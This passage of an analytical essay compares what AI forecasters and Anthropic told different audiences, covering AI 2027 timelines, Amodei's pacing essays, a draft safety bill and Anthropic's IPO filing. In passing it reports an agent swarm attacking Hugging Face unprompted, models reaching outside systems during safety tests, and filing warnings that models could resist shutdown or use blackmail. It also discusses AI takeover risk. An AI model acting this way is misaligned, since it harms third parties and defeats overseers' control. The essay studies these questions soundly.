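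In August 2026 the AI 2027 team reviewed its predictions again and concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would arrive after 26 to 33 months, between late spring and the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow between the spring of 2028 and early 2029.

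This arithmetic is crude because it assumes a constant ratio. The scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 as AI takes over AI research, and if that feedback is weaker than the authors imagined, reality will fall further behind the scenario. Both men's January medians were later than these dates, so they presumably expected this at the time. The authors also have a reputation to protect and chose how to grade their own work, although anyone can look up the benchmark scores and grade it again.

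### Who reads the footnotes

A persistent reader can work out what Kokotajlo and Lifland believed in April 2025 with more confidence than for almost any other author in these cases. The reader can learn from the footnote that the title isn't a median, find the medians in the dated forecasts, and use the published model to see which assumptions produce an early date. The later updates also help, because authors who wanted only to alarm people would have had little reason to publish medians that kept moving away from 2027, as these did throughout 2025.

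Nobody seems to have published a count of the readers who opened a footnote or a supplement. The newspaper errors are the best evidence available, and they are discouraging because reporters writing about the forecasts had more reason than most people to check them. But the team listed only articles with errors, so the list can't show what share of journalists reported the forecasts correctly. In the comments under the January post, one reader thanked the authors for clearing things up after the headlines, and another advised them to use a fixed set of words for probabilities.

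## Anthropic's plan as told to the public, investors and Congress

Anthropic gave different readers different documents, whereas *AI 2027* has one text for everyone, with a qualification in a footnote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay for the public in September 2026 and a sequel in November. In between, his staff showed a draft law to congressional offices, and the company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. All four documents came out within three months, so Anthropic had less time to change its mind than OpenAI's founders did between 2015 and 2019.

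### Amodei's rules for talking about danger

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, Amodei explained why he had mostly discussed risks until then. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while careful work could change the risks. He also worried that an AI executive who praised AI would sound like a propagandist or a prophet, and that talk of the far future would sound like science fiction. He decided to write about the benefits because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them. He chose his subjects for their effect on readers, so these reasons don't show how likely he thinks a disaster is.

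In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His first rule for discussing them was to avoid "doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that some earlier campaigns had used language that recalled religion or science fiction and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

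Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked many things about Amodei's essay but thought its weakest part was its treatment of people more worried than Amodei. He considered "quasi-religious" a slur that lowers their standing without answering their arguments. In his paraphrase, the essay's central message was that AI might kill everyone, but that one should be careful not to say so too plainly or ask for too great a sacrifice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post objected to Amodei's claim that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. The commenter said pessimists had carefully argued for that conclusion.

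The best reply is that Amodei was writing for other people. Mowshowitz concedes that the essay suits readers who know the basics, haven't thought much about them, and will listen to Amodei because of who he is. Such readers may well stop reading at the first sentence that sounds like prophecy. Amodei also asked that the search for evidence of danger be able to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger", which Lawfare praised. This is a fair defence of his tone, but it doesn't make his description of the pessimists accurate.

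Amodei's later omissions are weaker evidence of his beliefs because he had publicly resolved to avoid anything like science fiction. When Hall, the invented economist, left loss of control out of her plan, a reader's estimate of the probability that it worried her fell from 0.5 to 0.36, assuming a worried author would omit it half the time. An author with Amodei's rule might omit extinction with probability 0.8 even if worried, and the estimate would then fall only to 0.47. Amodei had also put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which is better evidence of his beliefs than any omission.

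### The September essay

On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

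He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He compared one possible result, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

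The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. Every measure that would slow it down depended on governments or on rivals, who would need an exemption from American antitrust law before they could discuss the matter.

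That was still a stronger commitment than Anthropic had made in June, when it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account by a programmer, calls the June offer a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### The draft bill

In June, Amodei had compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, because he wanted them to move faster. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the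 Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

Anthropic's lobbyists turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

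Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government couldn't act against a model that might kill only a few people. But the bill's threshold of 50 deaths is very low for someone worried about extinction. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle to government action, because Amodei warned of a swarm 6 to 12 months away, and a judge might not call that imminent. Automated AI research, one of his four areas in June, is not among the bill's three grounds for blocking a model.

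The bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so the argument was about whether the bill was strong enough. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

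Bullock offered a kinder explanation. The draft is weakest on new regulations and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Either a wish to escape regulation or a fear of an abusive president could explain these clauses.

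Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that weekend. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new that his team was still working out whether it could put them into a bill. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere, and that Anthropic had to address their concerns. He promised to revise the override.

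Cimino thereby acknowledged that the draft took account of what legislators would accept. MIRI's rules forbid this kind of compromise, but it can be sincere. Suppose a strong bill would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points and has a 5 percent chance of passing, while a weak bill would cut it by 10 points and has a 30 percent chance. On average, pushing the strong bill cuts the risk by 2 points and pushing the weak one cuts it by 3, so a worried lobbyist should push the weak one. But if the weak bill also cancels state laws that cut the risk by 5 points, its average benefit falls to 1.5 points. Two people equally afraid of AI could disagree about Anthropic's draft simply because they disagree about how much protection state laws provide.

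### Ninety-three pages of risks

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, more than three months before the first pacing essay, and filed the public version on 26 October.

The threat of lawsuits makes the facts in a prospectus more credible than those in an essay, but it makes the warnings less informative, because a company can later defend itself by pointing to the risks it listed. An article in The State of AI argued that Anthropic could talk about existential risk at little risk to itself until a prospectus made it liable for what it said. That is only partly right, because a company faces much more liability for omitting a warning than for exaggerating one.

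Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would be 95% likely to include a sentence on existential risk if the executives feared extinction, and 80% likely if they didn't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the executives feared extinction should raise that only to 54% after finding the sentence.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised them or let them run with great autonomy. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, or 28 percent. SpaceX, which also went public in 2026, used 38 of more than 250 pages, at most about 15 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that models could "resist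 shutdown" or engage in "blackmail" to keep themselves running. But it also quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", nearly the opposite of the conclusion in the headlines. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk briefly, in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

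Both accounts can be right, because the journalists counted pages and Mowshowitz judged emphasis. Many of the 93 pages cover risks that any company might list, such as losing key staff. The more unusual warnings tend to end with commercial consequences. For example, Anthropic says its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or a damaged reputation and "could adversely affect our business".

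A risk section tells shareholders how they might lose money, and extinction fits that purpose badly. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between the two can therefore ignore the possibility, but not if he is also asking whether his money would make extinction more likely.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing may reflect the events of 2026 more than anyone's beliefs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, relaying Reuters, says the public filing contains more risk disclosures than the confidential draft. The new disclosures include incidents in which four Anthropic models reached outside computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. A company with such incidents on its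 record needs to include more warnings, whatever its executives think about extinction.

Shareholders could not stop Anthropic from slowing down, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. Investors could still offer a lower price or refuse to buy, so the founders had a reason to sound cautious about costly safety measures until the listing. After it, they have less reason to do so than most executives.

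### One delay, told twice

The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for a new model by "more than a month" so that it could first protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, with a warning that such measures could reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest listing on record. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done on its own. The best-known step was postponing the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports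 that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Tech Trenches describes this as "Same fact, two audiences". The two accounts are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month, and almost certainly concern the same training run. The prospectus described a possible loss to investors, and the essay presented it to the public as a demonstration of responsibility. The essay also gives alignment as a reason, while press accounts of the prospectus mention only theft. Hall did much the same when she told her committee that licensed laboratories would be harder for spies to rob. Investors can easily see why a company would protect its most valuable property, but they might have wondered what "improving alignment" would cost them. Alternatively,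 Anthropic may have decided to spend the time on alignment only after it had filed.

The two documents are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so Amodei could have relabelled an ordinary slip. But a false claim in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even the Tech Trenches piece concludes for that reason that something was moved. The filing also dates the decision to 26 October or earlier, so Amodei didn't invent the delay for his essay, although he chose when to publicise it.

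It is harder to say how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* notes that he qualified this in a footnote, writing that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic released its commercial products on schedule that autumn, including two new models ten days before the listing.

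A company that worried only about thieves might also have delayed. If an Anthropic that feared catastrophe would delay with probability 0.5, and one that only wanted to protect its property would delay with probability 0.3, the delay raises a reader's estimate that Anthropic fears catastrophe from 0.5 to about 0.63. The work on alignment would be stronger evidence, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Amodei's account of it. His account does carry some legal weight, because executives of a listed company can face lawsuits for misleading shareholders, even in an essay.

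Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost nothing, because index funds had to buy the stock by the close of trading for unrelated reasons. It also can't show what Anthropic expected when it made the decision more than a month earlier.

Other steps in the second essay required Anthropic to give something up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. With about 5,300 employees, the company could spare them, but they would otherwise have been improving its products.

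### AI that builds its successor

The documents differ most on recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic told the public that AI could not yet design its own successor. It said this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

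Anthropic's prospectus gave investors a different picture. Mowshowitz reads it as making self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the risk section, Anthropic does warn that models could pass hidden flaws on to their successors, and that progress could outpace its ability to make new models safe. Five weeks later Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

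These statements don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei uses "full" to mean that a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He wants Congress to make companies give researchers 60 to 90 days to study a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. A company could automate most of the work of building its next model and still pause every few months for inspection. But a shareholder who read only the prospectus would expect Anthropic to automate its research as fast as it could, while someone who read only the essay would expect it to hold back.

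Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, with safety research exempt. It may be unwilling to wait two or three months while its rivals don't, which would fit what Amodei wrote in September about needing coordination. It may also want credit for a rule that burdens it little.

The table sets out the four documents in order.

| Document | Worst dangers | AI building AI | Slowing down alone | Regulation and state law |
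|---|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, 12 September | A swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | To pursue "very carefully, if at all" | Anthropic admits evaluators alone, but limits on pace need rivals and governments | Governments should make evaluators compulsory |
| Draft bill, reported 16 October | A judge may block a model over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Not a ground for blocking a model | No rules on pacing | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
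| Prospectus, 26 October | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", mentioned briefly | A risk, but also the core of the business plan, according to Mowshowitz | Pacing only with the rest of the industry, according to Mowshowitz, though it discloses the delay | New regulation is a threat to the business |
| Second essay, 30 November | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | The full version is "dangerous and ill-advised" | Anthropic delays one training run and tries a 14-day wait | Federal law as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas |

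### Marketing, alarm, or a different form to fill in

Many people have taken Amodei's warnings for marketing. When the first essay came out, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations ranging from a ploy ahead of the stock market listing to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. However, Mowshowitz found Anthropic trying to sound normal in its prospectus, which should have been its most frightening document if fear of AI sold shares.

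In a better version of the marketing theory, Anthropic alarms the people who respond well to alarm, such as recruits and journalists, and reassures investors. Amodei's second essay gives this some support. He describes recruiting thousands of people, many of whom came because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention the practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

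A reputation for safety attracts staff to Anthropic, as Amodei openly says. But he was working on AI safety in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, and he published his second essay after the listing had raised $81 billion. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. It apparently didn't publicise what it had lost by doing so until October, when Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic had delayed the model for publicity, it would probably have publicised the loss sooner.

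Some critics think the intended audience is the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation made for laboratories with large legal teams will let established companies write the rules and shut others out. The framework behind the draft bill would exempt most of those others. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. That weakens Le Pogam's argument, although a start-up that grew large enough would eventually have to comply.

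The evidence for sincere alarm comes partly from Anthropic's staff. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Infobae reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, said there was no plan. People who say such things shortly before their employer sells shares are unlikely to be saying them as marketing.

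According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His opinion of his old colleagues is particularly useful because he had just quit in protest, and calling their work a sham would have strengthened his case. But he had joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, as many of its staff presumably did, so their fears are better evidence about the people Anthropic attracts than about Amodei.

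In his September essay, Amodei agrees with much of what Coxon said about the danger. Infobae compared the two men and found that they differ mainly on what to do about it, since Coxon left and Amodei made most of the slowdown conditional on what others do.

The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence of sincerity. Amodei promised that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. If a sincere company would agree to this with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.2, the commitment should raise a reader's estimate that Anthropic is sincere from 0.5 to 0.75.

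Mowshowitz thinks the labs have since given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If an insincere company would accept this weaker arrangement with probability 0.45, the estimate should rise only to 0.57. OpenAI made the same commitment soon after Anthropic, which also made it less of a sacrifice, because neither company had to admit evaluators while its main rival kept them out.

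The evaluator METR has already published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's help. METR based this on a review of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The estimate supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. It doesn't test whether Anthropic would let evaluators publish an unwelcome finding, because shareholders such as Aschenbrenner's fund would probably have welcomed this one.

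Many of the differences can be explained without a theory about motives. A risk factor is supposed to describe harm to the business, and a bill has to contain rules that a court can apply, so neither has much room for Amodei's fears about a swarm. This explains why the prospectus has a flat tone and, if Cimino is right, why the bill leaves out pacing.

It doesn't explain the override of state law. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor rather than a ceiling, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Those qualifications leave room for exceptions, which could include the three in the draft bill. But those three cover much of what Amodei wants AI laws to require, and a state legislator who read only the essay would not guess that his company had proposed overriding her state's rules on them.

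Anthropic may have changed its position between October and November. After a weekend of criticism, Cimino promised to revise the override, and Amodei then stated the limits on it more firmly. The dates are consistent with a change of belief, a response to pressure, or a return to what Anthropic had said in June, before the draft departed from it.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if everyone else did, and in September it committed only to evaluators. By 26 October it had decided to delay a training run without waiting for others. In the filing that reported this decision, Anthropic also told investors, on Mowshowitz's reading, that pacing had to be industry-wide. It was therefore doing slightly more than it told investors it would do, whereas a company that exaggerated its caution would be expected to do less.

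### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei opposed a halt in both essays, and in the second he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The invented author makes a similar claim in telling security officials that a moratorium is not viable. Like that claim, Amodei's is weak evidence of his views, because the head of an AI company with new shareholders would probably make it whether or not he believed it.

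Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If China agreed to a pause that everyone could verify, only the first reason would disappear. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no, in which case his position doesn't depend on his stated worry about authoritarian states.

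Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He didn't say what would convince him.

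## What the six cases imply for finding real disagreements

Amodei did not say what would change his mind, although that would do the most to show where he disagrees with people who want a halt. Most of the other authors did not say either, so readers have to infer it from what else the authors wrote and did.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Intended readers | Best outside evidence | Gap between text and belief | What stayed the same |
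|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch, 2015 | Recruits | The founders' private emails | Omission and reframing of why, and for how long, OpenAI would share its research | Everyone should benefit from AI |
| MIRI, 2024 onwards | Policymakers | Posts for its own supporters | Small omissions, and softer wording in its governance papers | Only a worldwide halt is enough |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Security officials and investors | The fund's holdings and the 2026 letter | Possible omission of the government project from the letter | Superintelligence by about 2028 |
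| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Security officials | Hendrycks's interview and earlier papers | Reframing of a danger to everyone as a danger to states | Rivals should deter any bid for superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The public and policymakers | Dated forecasts and Plan A | Emphasis on the most likely year, with later medians in a footnote | An unchecked race ends in extinction or rule by a few |
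| Anthropic, 2026 | The public, Congress and investors | The documents compared with one another, and a delayed training run | Changes of emphasis, and a shifting position on state law | Any large slowdown has to include rivals |

Nobody in these cases clearly lied about a belief, even in the closest case, OpenAI's announcement of $1 billion.

The authors changed their requests and forecasts less than the reasons they gave. MIRI asked officials and supporters for the same halt, Hendrycks defended deterrence both to security specialists and to people who fear extinction, and Aschenbrenner kept his timeline for more than two years. Different requests in two plans are therefore better evidence of a real disagreement than different reasons alone. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's position on state law.

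The authors also toned down the danger more often than they played it up. Hendrycks left extinction out of his summary for officials, Anthropic mentioned it briefly to investors, and MIRI's governance researchers wrote more cautiously than its communications manager. Only *AI 2027* clearly gave its authors' most dramatic estimate the most prominence. Lawmakers who assume that AI insiders exaggerate the danger may be correcting in the wrong direction, at least for texts addressed to them.

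Testimony from inside the policy world supports this. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of the think tank CeSIA writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely in private obscure the subject in public. About ten civil society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation and named no specific risk in it, because they feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if they did. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. But it had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets.

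The same post reports that fewer than 1 percent of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI explicitly described the risk as existential, and attributes this partly to self-censorship. The low share is much weaker evidence of self-censorship than the story of the joint letter, since most of the organisations may never have worried about extinction.

The six cases show what kinds of gap exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common those gaps are, because all six are cases that outsiders can check. They could overstate the problem. OpenAI's emails became public because its founders fell out, and people who fall out may have had more to hide than partners who stay friends. The cases could also understate it, because MIRI and the AI Futures Project published most of the evidence about themselves, and a less candid organisation would have left less to find.

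### Two plans that disagree about a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* and MIRI's draft agreement seem to disagree about whether a treaty can work. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a halt by agreement, partly because they think countries would break it, while Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead one. Someone who read both plans as reports would take this to be the crux.

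There are at least three explanations for the conflict, and they predict different things about what the authors would say elsewhere.

| Explanation | What the treaty's critics would say elsewhere | What its supporters would say elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about feasibility | The same thing, even to people who would welcome a treaty | That a treaty has a decent chance, even among friends |
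| Different readers | Something kinder about treaties when officials aren't listening | That they have doubts, when talking to friends |
| Different interests | The same thing to everyone, even after someone has answered their objections | The same thing to everyone, even after someone has shown it can't work |

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that one of the critics believes her objection, was tailoring her plan to officials, or was protecting an interest. He then finds that she repeated the objection to people who wanted a treaty. He might expect this with probability 0.8 if she believes it, 0.2 if she was tailoring her plan, and 0.7 if she was protecting an interest. His estimates for the three explanations become 47, 12 and 41 percent. Her consistency makes tailoring unlikely, but it is only weak evidence for conviction over self-interest.

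To separate belief from self-interest, he needs a statement she made against her own interest. Say she would make one with probability 0.1 if she were writing out of self-interest, and 0.4 if she were stating her beliefs or tailoring the plan to its readers. Finding one would then change the estimates to 68 percent for belief, 17 percent for tailoring and 15 percent for self-interest.

Hendrycks probably believes what he wrote about halts. He repeated his case on LessWrong, where many readers would have preferred a treaty. He has an interest because he advises xAI, but an adviser who cared mainly about that company would be unlikely to propose that governments threaten to sabotage AI data centres.

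At MIRI, by contrast, Bourgon told supporters that policy efforts of this kind seemed very unlikely to succeed, which is what the "different readers" explanation predicts. Other people who call for a treaty don't expect one either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they put the chance of a signed deal failing or badly weakening in its first decade at about 48 percent.

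Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappears, because neither side expects governments to sign a treaty soon. The rest depends partly on what "unworkable" means. It could mean that leaders would refuse to sign, that inspectors would fail to catch cheating, or that the deal would break down later. Plan A presents a pessimistic view of the signing, an optimistic view of inspections, and no firm view of how long the deal would last. Friedman's main objection is that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on, so he could accept all its claims about tracing chips and still reject it.

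A less visible disagreement then appears over how far AI can advance before it becomes too dangerous. Hendrycks wants to postpone superintelligence while ordinary AI keeps improving, and some of his proposals would speed up that improvement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep today's applications but limit the scale of training and forbid much of the research. They would lose much of their reason for such strict limits if they became convinced that AI could safely improve until just short of superintelligence, and Hendrycks would presumably want stricter limits if he came to think that the danger starts much earlier.

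People who support the same plan can also disagree about a crux. Herd writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that AI that works as intended will quickly take a large share of jobs, and that AI that doesn't "takes our planet". Two legislators could therefore support the same slowdown while disagreeing about whether anyone can control AI. If researchers showed that control was possible, the legislator who feared AI takeover might withdraw her support, but the one worried about jobs would have no reason to.

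Allies have a motive for leaving such differences out. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that when members of a movement publicly call one another wrong, they give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all. As a remedy, it proposes working out why people who look aligned from outside hold such different beliefs.

### A procedure for reading a plan

The following steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Plan A is a useful example because its authors have talked about it to many different people.

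1. Identify the reader. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. He also predicted that a US president will one day panic about AI, and hoped that terms like "Plan A" would be part of public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. He was probably writing for the people who will advise that president, and for anyone who might reach them first.

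2. Mark what that reader wants to hear. Most politicians want economic growth, and Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A offers triple-digit growth to people who were asking for double-digit. He calls it a coincidence that the safest plan would also please those who want AI to go faster, and says the rest of the team wasn't trying to please them. That may be true, but a team with doubts about the growth figures would have been tempted to include them anyway, so they reveal little about what the authors believe.

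3. Look for statements against interest. The 3 to 15 percent chance of success is one, since an official who wanted to dismiss the plan could simply quote it. Friedman credits the authors with honesty for admitting it and then uses the admission against them, which shows that it had a cost.

4. Compare texts for other readers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, had estimated in 2025 that a plan of this kind would leave a 7 percent chance of AI takeover. His figure for the 2040 version is about 19 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, which explains that the lower figure needs a nearly ideal deal. Someone who only wanted to sell Plan A would have kept using the 7 percent.

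5. Look for costly acts and dated forecasts, and check which belief they support. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it reckless, and he was forecasting AGI for 2027 as early as 2022. Both are good evidence that he is worried and expects AGI soon. Neither shows whether he thinks China would agree to a deal.

6. Ask the author what would change the recommendation. Alexander says the team asked him to stress that Plan A is provisional, and that they would recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if their calculations required it. That tells readers what might change the speed but not what would make the authors abandon the deal. They might do so if Beijing refused to negotiate, or if each side could hide a tenth of its chips instead of 1.5 percent. An interviewer can ask about such cases. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present a podcast in which Kokotajlo discussed the likeliest alternatives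 to Plan A, both good and disastrous.

A reader should finish the first two steps before studying the plan's arguments. If he decides afterwards what the audience wanted to hear, he will be tempted to put every claim he dislikes on the list.

### Formats that separate belief from political judgement

Readers would have to infer less if authors separated what they think about AI from what they think politicians will do. Greenblatt's "Plans A, B, C, and D", a 2025 post from Redwood Research, does this by offering a different plan for each level of political will. Plan D is for something like today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is for a world with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown, and Plans B and C fall in between. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent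 under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A.

An example with only two of the levels shows why this helps. Suppose two researchers both put the overall risk of takeover at 41 percent. One thinks a Plan A deal has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cut the risk from 45 percent to 7. The other thinks a deal has a 40 percent chance but would cut the risk only from 45 percent to 35. If they published just their overall figures, they would seem to agree. But raising the chance of a deal by ten points would lower the risk by 3.8 points on the first researcher's estimates and by only one point on the second's, so the first should probably lobby governments for a deal while the second should probably work on something else.

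CeSIA's head complains in *The current bottleneck is political will* that this framework treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could raise it. This is a fair warning to anyone who settles on Plan D because it matches present conditions. But the separate estimates also show how much raising political will would help, which campaigners need to know.

Another format lists the conditions a plan depends on. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* does this for Google's safety plan of April 2025, and finds eight conditions that must all hold. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the plan would have a 43 percent chance of working. According to the post, conditions that can be met in more than one way are better. For example, one part of Google's plan can work if either the AI that helps with later research can be aligned or its misalignment is easy to spot.

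When a plan comes with a list of the conditions it depends on, a critic can point to the one she rejects, which gives both sides a possible crux. An outsider wrote the list for Google's plan. A company writing its own list could leave out the condition it least expects to meet.

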